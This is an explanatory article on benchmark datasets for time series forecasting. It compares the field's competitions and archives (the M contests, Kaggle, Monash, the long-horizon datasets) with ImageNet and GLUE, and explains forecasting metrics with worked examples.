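# General benchmark datasets for time series forecasting: the shortage compared with ImageNet and GLUE, and what foundation models have changed

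## What did ImageNet and GLUE give their fields?

A time series is a record of one or more quantities in time order, usually at regular intervals, such as a city's hourly electricity use, a shop's daily sales or a country's monthly unemployment rate. Forecasting means predicting the values that come next. Power companies, retailers and governments rely on it, and researchers have worked on forecasting methods for decades, from short statistical formulas to deep neural networks.

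For a long time, forecasters had no common benchmark for comparing methods. In image recognition almost everyone worked with ImageNet, and in language processing almost everyone worked with GLUE. Forecasters had competitions such as M4, public archives, and a handful of small test sets that researchers reused out of habit. They often describe what is missing by comparison with the other two fields. When Salesforce introduced its forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval, it pointed out that language research had GLUE and forecasting had nothing as comprehensive. The comparison matters more now that developers build time series foundation models, which they train once on many series and then apply to series outside that training. ImageNet's challenge and GLUE both belong to the past, but what they did for their fields explains what forecasters are asking for.

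### ImageNet and its yearly challenge

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by subject, first described by Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and their collaborators in 2009. They took the categories from WordNet, an English word database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and gathered candidate pictures through image search engines. They then paid people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to check the pictures, with several people voting on whether each one matched its category. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, and an independent check of a sample found 99.7% of the labels correct.

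The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits the field's progress more to the ImageNet contest than to the dataset itself. From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly challenge on a subset of 1,000 ImageNet categories. From 2012 it had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning and 100,000 test images. Competitors received the test images without labels, submitted their systems' predictions, and got a score back from the organisers' server. The standard measure was "top-5 error", the share of images for which the true category was not among a system's five guesses. The leading contest before it, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010.

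| Year | Winning top-5 error, image classification | Entries to the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 |

The error rates up to 2014 are from Russakovsky and colleagues. The later rates and the number of entries are from the organisers' closing slides (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*).

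The big drop in error came in 2012. Earlier winners had computed hand-designed features of each image and fed them to a fairly simple classifier. A team from the University of Toronto instead trained AlexNet, a neural network with 60 million parameters, directly on the pixels. It missed 16.4% of the images, while the runner-up missed 26.2%. A year later the vast majority of entries used the same kind of network, and by 2014 all the top entries did.

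In 2015 the winning network, ResNet, had a lower error rate than a trained human, whose rate is usually given as about 5%. That figure rests on only one person, whose error rate Russakovsky and colleagues measured at 5.1% on 1,500 images after practice on 500. A second person, who practised on 100 images, got 12.0%, mostly because they did not remember that the right category was on the list. Still, with the networks' error under 3%, there was little improvement left to measure, and ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced that the workshop of July 2017 would mark the end of the competitions.

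### GLUE

*GLUE*, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), came out in April 2018 and combined nine English tasks from existing datasets. Systems had to judge, for example, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was positive, or whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. Several tasks involved judging whether one sentence followed from another. The test labels for four of the datasets were private, so anyone who wanted a score had to upload answers to the GLUE website, which averaged each system's results over the nine tasks and ranked all systems in a single public list.

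The best system the GLUE team tried at launch averaged 70.0 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT then reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By early July 2019, a little over a year after launch, the top score was 88.4, above the 87.1 scored by non-expert human annotators. On one task, judging whether a text implies a given statement, accuracy rose from about 56%, close to guessing, to 86.3%.

In response, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) introduced *SuperGLUE*, a set of eight harder tasks, two of them from GLUE. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had passed the human score on SuperGLUE too.

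Models overtook the human average score on GLUE without mastering language understanding. The SuperGLUE paper reported that, at that point, models scored 0.42 on GLUE's separate diagnostic set of hand-made sentence pairs, which test points such as negation. People scored 0.80 on the same set, and guessing scores 0.

### Training data, a yardstick and a contest

Wanting "an ImageNet for forecasting" is different from wanting "a GLUE for forecasting", because the two resources served different purposes.

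ImageNet supplied enough training data to be useful beyond its own task. Researchers would pretrain a network, or train it first, on ImageNet and then adjust it to another problem with far fewer pictures. The ImageNet challenge also showed the benefit of extra data on a smaller scale. Its object detection track asked systems to find and name every object in a picture, and teams could add the classification images to their training data. In 2014 the extra images raised one Amsterdam team's detection score from 32.0 to 35.4 out of 100, and Russakovsky and colleagues put the usual gain at 1 to 4 points. Competition over methods helped too. They estimated that better methods had added 5.8 points to the same team's score in a year.

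GLUE supplied rather little training data. Its nine training sets total about 950,000 examples, but three tasks account for nine tenths of them, and the smallest set has 634. Some sets are deliberately small so that a system needs knowledge of English from elsewhere. GPT and BERT acquired it by pretraining on huge amounts of unlabelled text unrelated to GLUE, and their developers used GLUE to show that the pretraining had worked.

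ImageNet and GLUE each gave their field a fixed test set with hidden labels and a single score for ranking competitors. ImageNet also held a yearly contest with a deadline, a list of winners and a workshop where the winners explained their methods, while GLUE accepted submissions through its website at any time.

Forecasters who want an equivalent of ImageNet mainly need a large, varied collection of time series to train on, while those who want an equivalent of GLUE need a trustworthy test, which could be far too small for training. Salesforce built GIFT-Eval with separate datasets for testing and pretraining, and kept the test series out of the pretraining data.

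Forecasting also differs from both older fields in where its labels come from. ImageNet needed many paid workers to label its images, but a time series needs no labellers because its later values are the correct answers for forecasts made from its earlier ones. This also makes test answers much harder to keep hidden. For example, a day's electricity demand is usually on a public website once the day has passed.

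### What a forecasting task consists of

Suppose a power company wants to predict a region's electricity use for each hour of next week. The *frequency* of its past demand data is how often a value was recorded, here every hour. The *horizon* is the number of future steps to predict, here 7 × 24 = 168. The *context* is the past values the model receives, perhaps the last eight weeks.

The company may know other useful things, which forecasters call *covariates*. Some do not change, such as the region's location. Some change but are known in advance, such as the dates of public holidays. Others are known only for the past, such as measured temperatures, for which the company has at best a weather forecast for next week. A model that can use covariates has an advantage in a week with a bank holiday. Univariate forecasting uses only a series' own past, while multivariate forecasting predicts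 several related series together, such as the demand of ten neighbouring regions.

Testing on one week would be risky because that week might contain a heatwave, so testers usually average the score over several rolling windows. The tester picks a cutoff, say midnight on a Sunday, gives the model all the data before it and scores the forecast for the next 168 hours. Then the cutoff moves forward a week, and the model forecasts again with the extra week of data. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a recent forecasting benchmark that also uses 168 steps for hourly energy demand, allows up to 20 windows for datasets with fewer than ten series and only one for those with more than 2,000. It also requires the number of past values before the first cutoff to be at least twice the horizon plus one, which is 337 hours in this example.

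A *forecasting task* consists of a dataset, a horizon, the cutoffs, the allowed covariates and the scoring rule. One dataset can yield several tasks. For example, predicting the next 24 hours and predicting the next week from the same electricity data are different tasks, and a score on one cannot replace a score on the other.

### Scoring a forecast

A benchmark that averages over many series needs a score that does not depend on the units, because an average error of 50 is excellent for a national grid in megawatts but terrible for a corner shop's daily sales. The most common such score is the *mean absolute scaled error* (MASE), which compares a model's errors with those of a very simple forecast.

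The simple forecast is the *seasonal naive forecast*, which repeats the value from one season earlier. For hourly electricity with a daily rhythm, the prediction for 3 p.m. tomorrow is the value at 3 p.m. today. MASE divides the model's average error over the horizon by the average error that this rule would have made on the series' own history:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}\left|y_t-\hat{y}_t\right|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

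Here *y* is the actual value, *ŷ* the forecast, *T* the length of the history, *H* the horizon and *m* the number of steps in a season. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses an invented series with four readings a day (*m* = 4), two days of history and a one-day horizon.

| | Night | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (history) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Day 2 (history) | 22 | 34 | 43 | 33 |
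| Day 3 (what happened) | 26 | 38 | 48 | 36 |
| Model's forecast for day 3 | 24 | 37 | 46 | 35 |
| Seasonal naive forecast for day 3 | 22 | 34 | 43 | 33 |

The denominator of MASE here is 3, the average of the differences between day 1 and day 2 (2, 4, 3 and 3). The model's errors on day 3 are 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.5, so its MASE is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The seasonal naive forecast's errors are 4, 4, 5 and 3, an average of 4, so its MASE is 4 / 3, or about 1.33.

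MASE divides a model's error by the naive forecast's error on the history, so a score below 1 only roughly means "better than the naive forecast" on the test. In the example, day 3 was harder to forecast than the history, so a model with a MASE of 1.1 would still have comfortably beaten the naive forecast that day. For this reason, benchmarks often also report a model's error as a fraction of the seasonal naive error on the same test, here 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. MASE is also unreliable when a product sells nothing for weeks, because the denominator approaches zero and the score becomes extremely large.

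MASE scores a single predicted number. A grid operator who must keep spare power stations ready wants to know more, such as the level that demand will exceed only one time in ten. That level is the 90% quantile, and the *quantile loss* scores forecasts of it by penalizing forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high. Suppose the forecast for the 90% quantile is 50. If demand turns out to be 54, the penalty in the version that Shchur and colleagues use is 2 × 0.9 × 4 = 7.2. If demand is 46, the penalty is 2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.8. Because the penalty for a forecast that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, the average loss is lowest in the long run when demand exceeds the forecast a tenth of the time. At the 50% quantile the two penalties are equal and the loss is the absolute error. A benchmark typically computes the loss at nine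 levels from 10% to 90%, and can then divide it by the same historical error as in MASE.

### Four tests of a general benchmark

A collection of such tasks is not enough to make an equivalent of ImageNet or GLUE. Useful tests are whether it covers many domains, is large enough, has common rules and is widely used.

*Many domains* means that the series come from unrelated areas, such as energy, retail, health and web traffic, and are sampled at different frequencies. An archive of only electricity data doesn't qualify, however large it is.

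*Sufficient size* depends on how the dataset is used. A training set has to be large enough for deep learning, and a test set has to be large enough to separate good models from slightly better ones. ImageNet's 100,000 test images were enough to do this. In 2014 the winner's error was 6.66% and the runner-up's 7.32%, and their 99.9% confidence intervals did not overlap. In forecasting, counting values can easily overstate a dataset's size. Two years of hourly demand contain 17,520 values but only 104 separate weeks, and one week tends to look much like the next.

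Common rules turn a dataset into a benchmark. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) name four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset with a fixed training and test split, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In forecasting, the rules also have to fix the horizon, the cutoffs and the covariates. If two papers use the same electricity data with different horizons, their scores can't be compared to tell which model is better. Freiesleben and Zezulka also require the test data to be independent of the models, which matters a great deal for models with enormous training sets.

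*Wide use* is the only one of these properties that nobody can build into a dataset, so a new benchmark cannot have it on the day of its release. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of data and metric that a community has taken up as its shared way of comparing methods. More than fifty institutions had entered the ImageNet challenge by 2014.

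### How general were the originals?

Raji and colleagues argue that ImageNet and GLUE were not general either. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Its categories were a hodgepodge, ranging from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". GLUE covered only single sentences and pairs of sentences in English. The choice of tasks also depended partly on convenience. The SuperGLUE team started with about 30 proposals and dropped many because of licences or awkward formats. Raji and colleagues do not deny that the benchmarks were useful, but they object to people reading a high score as progress in "vision" or "language understanding" in general. They conclude that no dataset can support such a reading.

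They are clearly right about the data, but whether this ruins the benchmarks depends on what one wants from them, and there is some evidence that they remain useful for comparing models. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset of the same scale as ImageNet but otherwise as different from it as they could manage, then trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt concludes that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracy figures do not, so researchers could still use a biased collection of photographs to find out which network was better.

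It would be rash to assume that rankings in forecasting will be as stable. Hardt warns that this stability belongs to the ImageNet era of one task and one score. Rankings on benchmarks that average over many tasks are less stable, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the leaders. A forecasting benchmark with many domains has to average over many tasks, so in this respect it is more like GLUE than ImageNet. No such benchmark will contain every kind of series, so a more realistic question is whether the ranking of models would stay the same if the series were replaced with others.

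## Which competitions and archives did forecasting have?

Forecasters were comparing methods on shared data long before ImageNet existed. Between 1981 and 2023, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his collaborators ran six contests called the M competitions. Entrants forecast the same series, and the organisers scored the forecasts against values the entrants had not seen. Companies ran similar contests on the website Kaggle, and in 2021 a group at Monash University in Australia published a large archive of series. Each of these resources meets some of the four tests of a general benchmark (many domains, sufficient size, common rules, wide use), but none meets them all.

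### The first M competitions

The contests grew out of an argument about whether complicated methods forecast better than simple ones. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series and found that simple ones did well against sophisticated ones. A typical simple method is exponential smoothing, which forecasts with a weighted average of past values, giving recent ones the most weight. Many statisticians preferred ARIMA models, which predict a value from earlier values and earlier forecast errors. An expert would fit one to each series by the "Box-Jenkins" procedure. Makridakis and Hibon presented their results to the Royal Statistical Society, where the reception was hostile. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* quotes the discussant Chris Chatfield, who suggested that the problem was the analysts' skill, as they were "more at home with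 simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins".

Makridakis responded with a contest in which other people would apply the methods. He and his colleagues collected 1,001 series from economics, industry and demography, of which 617 were monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. They held back the last 18 months, eight quarters or six years of each series to test the forecasts. All seven participants were people Makridakis knew and had invited by telephone or post, according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021), although Hyndman describes the contest as open to anyone. The contest covered 15 methods and nine variations of them.

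The results, published in 1982, supported the 1979 study. Sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and averaging the forecasts of several methods beat the individual methods on average. The ranking of the methods also changed with the forecast horizon and the error measure, so the choice of measure could decide which method won.

The second contest had only 29 series and let forecasters use their own judgement. The third, M3, returned to the original format with 3,003 series, and Makridakis and Hibon published the results in 2000. They scored entries by the *symmetric mean absolute percentage error* (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. A new method called Theta and the commercial program ForecastPro did especially well. Makridakis and Hibon concluded that simple methods had again competed well with complex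 ones. Hyndman points out that neither Theta nor ForecastPro looked simple at the time, although he and a colleague later showed that Theta is little more than exponential smoothing with a steady drift added.

The one neural network in M3 did poorly. To encourage more neural networks, Sven Crone organised the NN3 contest in 2006 on 111 of the monthly M3 series. It attracted more than 60 algorithms, none of which outperformed the original M3 entrants. Forecasters took this as further evidence that neural networks did not suit forecasting.

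But the longest series in NN3 had only 126 values, far too few to train a neural network on one series at a time. In *Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl (2017) explain that as a company collects more data, it usually gets more series of the same kind, such as sales records for thousands of products, rather than longer ones, and that a network can learn from all of them together. Forecasters call this *cross-learning*, and they call a model trained this way a *global model*. Slawek Smyl had already used a network of this type to win a small contest for monthly series in 2016.

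Statistical forecasters used the M3 series for almost two decades, which made the data less useful as a test. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *The M4 competition*, write that forecasting methods had come to overfit M3, and that some researchers tuned their methods to test values that were already public. ImageNet's organisers avoided this problem by keeping the test labels on their own server, but the M3 organisers had published everything so that others could check the results.

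### M4: 100,000 series, once

M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 and was more than thirty times the size of M3. Its 100,000 series came from business, finance, economics, industry and demography. The organisers gave entrants the histories, asked for forecasts of the next values, and released the test data on 4 July. They scored forecasts by the *overall weighted average* (OWA), which compares a method with the Naive 2 baseline. Naive 2 removes any seasonal pattern from a series, repeats the last value, and restores the pattern.

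$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE of Naive 2}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE of Naive 2}}\right)$$

If a method's sMAPE is 10% lower than the baseline's and its MASE 6% lower, its OWA is (0.90 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.92. For the first time in an M competition, entrants could also submit 95% prediction intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

The M4 contest drew 248 individuals and teams from 48 countries, but only about 50 submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compared these entries and the organisers' own reference methods, 61 in total.

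Smyl, by then at Uber, won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing, which had separate parameters for each series, and a neural network that learned from many series at once. The University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and Their Far-Reaching Contributions to the Theory and Practice* reports that his sMAPE was close to 10% better than that of the organisers' benchmark, a combination of simple methods. A team from the University of A Coruña and Monash University came second with a weighted average of forecasts from seven statistical methods and one machine learning method, using another machine learning algorithm to choose the weights. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. None of the six entries that relied on machine learning alone beat the simple combination, and only one beat Naive 2.

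The M4 organisers predicted before the contest that simple methods would come close to the best ones and that off-the-shelf machine learning would perform poorly. Bojer and Meldgaard (2021) note in *Kaggle forecasting competitions* that only the second prediction was right. The top two entries were both complicated, and both learned across series, an approach that none of the earlier M contests had rewarded.

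M4 is the closest of the M competitions to ImageNet in scale, and its test was large enough to make a win by luck very unlikely. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who introduced the TIME forecasting benchmark, call M4 a milestone because it was large enough to evaluate deep learning models. They also place it at the start of standardised testing in the field.

It still differs from a machine learning benchmark in several ways, and the first is its composition. The series counts and horizons below are from *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2021), and the typical lengths are from the 2021 review by Makridakis and colleagues.

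| Frequency | Series in M4 | Median length of history | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 29 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 88 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 202 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 934 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 2,940 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 960 | 48 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the M4 collection, and half of the yearly series have fewer than 30 values. All the series came from ForeDeCk, a database maintained at the National Technical University of Athens by a team that also helped run the competition. The organisers excluded series with missing values or long runs of zeros, which are common in real sales data. They supplied no covariates, and they withheld the dates because entrants might have used them to look up the actual values.

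M4 entrants also forecast each series only once, from a single cutoff instead of several rolling ones. The contest was held only once, whereas ImageNet's entrants could build on the previous year's winner and test against the same standard. Anyone using M4 since July 2018 has had access to the test values.

The company behind ForecastPro won M4's weekly category, but its team noted that many of the weekly series were unlike those they met in business. Forecasters at Google made a similar complaint, and asked for more high-frequency series, for covariates, and for information on how series relate to one another, such as which products belong to which department. The organisers accepted these points and designed M5 to address them.

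### Kaggle and M5

Companies had been running contests with that kind of data for years on Kaggle, a website where an organisation posts a dataset and a prize and anyone can compete. Entrants upload predictions, see their score on a public leaderboard at once, and can then try again. Kaggle decides the final ranking on separate hidden values, so that nobody can win by tuning to the public score. Forecasting researchers paid little attention to these contests until Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six of them.

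| Contest | Series | Horizon | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales (2014) | 3,331 weekly | 39 weeks | Statistical methods |
| Walmart sales in stormy weather (2015) | 255 daily | Gaps of up to 7 days | Regression |
| Rossmann drugstore sales (2015) | 1,115 daily | 48 days | Boosted trees |
| Wikipedia page views (2017) | About 145,000 daily | 12 to 42 days | Neural networks |
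| Corporación Favorita groceries (2018) | About 210,000 daily | 16 days | Boosted trees and neural networks |
| Recruit restaurant visits (2018) | 821 daily | 39 days | Boosted trees and neural networks |

*Gradient boosted trees* add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. They do not handle time on their own, so entrants gave them summaries of the past. The Rossmann winner used moving averages of sales and the number of days until and since each holiday.

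In all six contests, the winner combined several models and learned across series. The better of two naive forecasts was between 35% and 290% worse than the winning entry. Covariates helped when their future values were known, as with promotions, holidays and restaurant reservations. Weather and economic indicators helped very little, even though entrants in some contests had the actual values rather than forecasts of them.

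Bojer and Meldgaard are cautious about concluding from the table that machine learning has overtaken statistics. Boosted trees and neural networks were still immature at the time of the two Walmart contests, so nobody can say who would win them today. The later datasets also suited machine learning better because they had many zeros and useful covariates. A well-built statistical entry still came eighth in the Wikipedia contest, about 6% behind the winner. Many of the top 25 in each contest never described their methods, so the evidence is incomplete.

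The data in Kaggle contests look more like the problems that businesses face than M4's do, but each contest covers one company or website, and nearly every one used a different error measure. Several contests had a weak official baseline that forecast zero for everything. The size of a dataset could also be misleading. A contest for the bakery company Grupo Bimbo had over 26 million series, but half of them had at most two values, and Bojer and Meldgaard left it out of their review. The Favorita winner had 55 months of sales data but got the best results by training on no more than the latest five.

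M5 combined the two traditions. It ran on Kaggle from March to June 2020 and used Walmart's daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, which make 30,490 series. Adding these up by department, category, store and state brought the total to 42,840 series. Entrants also received prices, promotions and a calendar of special events, and had to forecast 28 days. One track scored point forecasts using squared errors, scaled much as in MASE, with more weight on products with higher revenue. The other scored forecasts of nine quantiles with the quantile loss. The two tracks had 8,229 participants from 101 countries.

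M5 was the first M competition in which pure machine learning beat the statistical methods, two years after all six pure machine learning entries had failed in M4. The best entries, which were fairly ordinary machine learning models, improved on the benchmarks by around 20%. YeonJun In, an undergraduate at Kyung Hee University in South Korea, won the accuracy track with an equally weighted average of boosted tree models. Nearly all of the top 50 used LightGBM, a boosted tree library.

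The change in data probably explains much of this reversal. Unlike most series in M4, those in M5 were related to one another and came with covariates. Makridakis and colleagues warn that findings from ten American grocery stores in 2016 may not hold for a Chinese grocer, or even for another American one in 2021. M5 is large enough and has common rules, but it does not cover many domains. It also had a single 28-day test period, which its organisers later called a drawback.

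### M6 and other live contests

A contest can also ask entrants to forecast the real future, so the answers don't exist yet when they submit. Makridakis and colleagues reviewed 17 major contests up to 2020, and only three worked this way. Live contests rule out leakage completely, but they last as long as the forecast horizon, and entrants tend to drop out if they have to submit repeatedly.

M6 was the first M competition since the small M2 in which entrants forecast events that had not yet happened. From February 2022 to February 2023, they forecast how 100 stocks and exchange-traded funds would perform relative to each other, and also chose how to invest in them. The prize money was $300,000. Oracle said in a blog post, *M6 the forecasting equivalent of ImageNet*, that the contest could transform financial forecasting as the ImageNet contest had transformed computer vision.

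Entrants in the competition struggled to forecast relative performance and to beat the market consistently, mainly because market prices are so hard to predict. The quality of a team's forecasts also had little to do with its investment decisions. Staněk (2025) examined the teams with the highest returns for their level of risk and found no good evidence that they did better than chance would produce among so many teams. Luck can decide the top places in such a competition, so it is a poor way to rank methods even if the organisers keep the answers secure.

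M6 appears to be the most recent M competition as of December 2026, but others have continued the live format. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) launched the AI Weather Quest in 2025, in which teams submit machine learning weather forecasts for three to four weeks ahead. ECMWF counted more than 30 teams and 50 models, ranked them openly over four 13-week periods, and scheduled the first year's final awards for September 2026. The International Institute of Forecasters has a contest for practitioners, and IIF (2025) announced the contest's second edition for 2026. Entrants describe a forecasting method they have used, and an executive must vouch in writing for its effect on the business. Neither contest is a general benchmark, since the first covers only weather and the second has no common data.

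### The UCR and Monash archives

Unlike a contest, an archive has no deadline or winner, and researchers can use it indefinitely. The neighbouring field of time series classification has had a good archive since 2002. Classification assigns a whole series to a category, for example by labelling a heartbeat recording as normal or abnormal. The UCR archive, from the University of California, Riverside, opened with 16 datasets and has grown to 128. Researchers at the University of East Anglia later added 30 datasets in which each example consists of several series.

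Forecasters had collections too, but Godahewa and colleagues argue that these treated each series as a separate dataset. ForeDeCk, M3 and M4 consist mostly of unrelated series, so they are of limited use for testing global models, which work best on series from similar sources, such as all the products in one shop or all the electricity meters in one city. Godahewa and colleagues published the Monash archive in 2021 to fill this gap, nearly two decades after UCR opened.

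The archive contains 20 collections of series and six very long single series. It covers tourism, banking, web traffic, energy, sales, economics, transport, health and nature, and includes the M1, M3 and M4 data. Some collections come at several frequencies, or in versions with and without missing values filled in, which brings the total to 50 datasets. The series range in length from 11 values for one tourism series to more than seven million for a record of solar power.

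The group also designed a text format, .tsf, for storing the datasets. Each file begins with facts about the whole dataset, such as its frequency, whether values are missing and a suggested horizon. Each line after that holds one series, giving its name, starting date and values in that order. One file, for example, holds the daily cash withdrawals from 111 British cash machines and suggests a horizon of 56 days. To give other researchers baselines, the group ran a set of standard methods, both traditional and global, on every dataset and published the forecasts, the code and the results on eight error measures.

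The Monash archive covers many domains more convincingly than any of the contests. Its size is harder to judge because three datasets (Wikipedia page views, sales at the Dominick's grocery chain, and M4) account for 95% of its roughly 380,000 series. Qiao and colleagues list it among the collections that contain poor-quality series, with extreme outliers or too many missing values.

The Monash archive's main weakness is that researchers score their own models, since the forecast horizon in each file is only a suggestion and all the values are public. Many later benchmarks took their data from Monash, but deep learning researchers mostly tested their models on a much smaller group of long-horizon datasets, which were easier to use.

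## What happened when research settled on a few small datasets?

According to Qiao and colleagues, deep learning papers on forecasting before 2021 typically tested their models on four to six datasets, and the datasets and rules varied from paper to paper. This changed with the two 2021 papers that introduced Informer and Autoformer, forecasting models based on the *transformer*, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The two teams tested on overlapping datasets in much the same way, and other researchers copied them. Their collection, often called LTSF (long-term time series forecasting) or LSF, soon became the most widely used test in the field.

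### The long-horizon datasets

The collection has six sources of data, which researchers usually count as nine datasets because one source, ETT ("electricity transformer temperature"), comes in four versions. The Informer paper introduced ETT. The Autoformer paper added the electricity, traffic, weather and influenza data, though the electricity data had been in a public archive at the University of California, Irvine for years. The exchange rates come from a 2017 paper by Lai and colleagues.

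| Dataset | Contents | Variables | Time steps | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Hourly transformer readings, July 2016 to July 2018 | 7 each | 17,420 | 720 steps (30 days) |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same every 15 minutes | 7 each | 69,680 | 720 steps (7.5 days) |
| Electricity | Hourly use by 321 customers, 2012 to 2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 720 steps (30 days) |
| Traffic | Hourly road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways | 862 | 17,544 | 720 steps (30 days) |
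| Weather | Measurements in Germany every 10 minutes during 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 720 steps (5 days) |
| Exchange | Daily exchange rates of eight countries from 1990 | 8 | 7,588 | 720 steps (almost 2 years) |
| Influenza (ILI) | Weekly US figures on patients with flu-like illness | 7 | 966 | 60 steps (60 weeks) |

Even the basic descriptions of these files vary. *OLinear* (2025) gives October 2010 as the end date of the exchange-rate data, while *A K-variate Time Series Is Worth K Words* (2022) gives 2016. The 2010 date is more plausible, since the 7,588 daily values would end in October 2010 if they ran consecutively from the start of 1990.

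In the usual test, researchers split each dataset in time order, typically with the first 70% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 20% for testing. The model receives a *look-back window* of past values, most often 96, and predicts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 (24, 36, 48 or 60 for the influenza dataset). The window moves forward one step and the model predicts again, until the window reaches the end of the test data. The score is the mean squared error (MSE) or mean absolute error (MAE) over all the steps, variables and windows, after rescaling the data so that the variables are comparable. Nine datasets and four prediction lengths make 36 rows in a results table, with the best score in each row in bold.

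These datasets are much smaller than they look, because most of their test windows overlap. The last fifth of the exchange-rate data, about 1,500 days, contains roughly 800 overlapping windows of 720 days but only two that don't overlap. The influenza test data has room for three separate 60-week windows. The datasets also cover few domains. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *TFB* that four popular multivariate forecasting benchmarks that draw on them each had around ten datasets from at most five domains, mainly traffic and electricity.

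### A linear model against the transformers

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers published a series of transformers for long-horizon forecasting, including LogTrans, Informer, Autoformer, Pyraformer and FEDformer. Informer won a best paper award at AAAI, a major AI conference. Then Zeng, Chen and colleagues, in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, a paper for the same conference in 2023, compared four of these models with one of the simplest methods possible:

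$$\hat{X} = WX$$

Here *X* is the look-back window of one variable, *X̂* is the forecast, and *W* is a table of weights. Each future value is a weighted sum of the past values. With 96 past values and 720 future ones, *W* has 69,120 weights, and the model uses the same weights for every variable in the dataset. Zeng and colleagues also tried two variants, DLinear and NLinear. DLinear splits the series into a smooth trend and a remainder and fits weights to each. NLinear subtracts the last observed value from the inputs and adds it back to the forecast.

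In most comparisons across the nine datasets, the best linear model's error was 20% to 50% lower than that of FEDformer, the strongest transformer at the time. FEDformer was competitive on ETTh1, although the paper's abstract says the linear models won "in all cases". In one experiment on that dataset, using 96 past values as input, FEDformer had a lower error than the plain linear model at all four horizons (0.376 against 0.395 at the shortest).

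In one experiment, Zeng and colleagues randomly shuffled the order of the past values before giving them to each model. On the exchange rates, this made the linear model's error 27% worse on average, while the errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer changed by about 0.1%. These transformers were apparently making almost no use of the order of the data. On ETTh1, FEDformer and Autoformer did appear to use the order, since shuffling raised their errors by 73% and 57%, but Informer's error rose by only 2%.

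Another experiment simplified Informer in steps, first replacing its attention with linear layers, then removing most of its other components, and finally leaving a single linear layer. This cut its error on the exchange rates at the 96-day horizon from 0.847 to 0.084. The error did not fall at every step, but the single layer was the most accurate version at every horizon. Longer look-back windows also made the linear models much more accurate, while the transformers stayed the same or got worse.

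Zeng and colleagues suspected that the transformers had looked so good because earlier papers compared them with weak baselines. The non-transformer baselines in those papers predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in as input, so errors accumulated over hundreds of steps. The transformers mostly predicted the whole horizon at once, and so did the linear models.

As in the first M competitions, a simple method had beaten sophisticated ones. This does not show that transformers cannot forecast. Zeng and colleagues limited their conclusion to the existing long-horizon benchmarks, and PatchTST, a later transformer that reads a series in short segments instead of single values, beat all the earlier transformers and lost to DLinear only occasionally. The testing is more worrying, because researchers had published several generations of models on the same datasets, apparently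 without any of them checking whether a weighted sum would do better.

### Exchange rates two years ahead

The exchange-rate task has drawn particular criticism. Models must predict eight exchange rates up to 720 days ahead from only their past values. The blog post *Time series benchmarks are broken* (2024), by a researcher at University College London, plots the dataset's yen-dollar rate beside an artificial *random walk*, a series in which every change is unpredictable, and the two look much alike. The best forecast for a random walk, whether for tomorrow or two years from now, is today's value, a rule forecasters call *persistence*.

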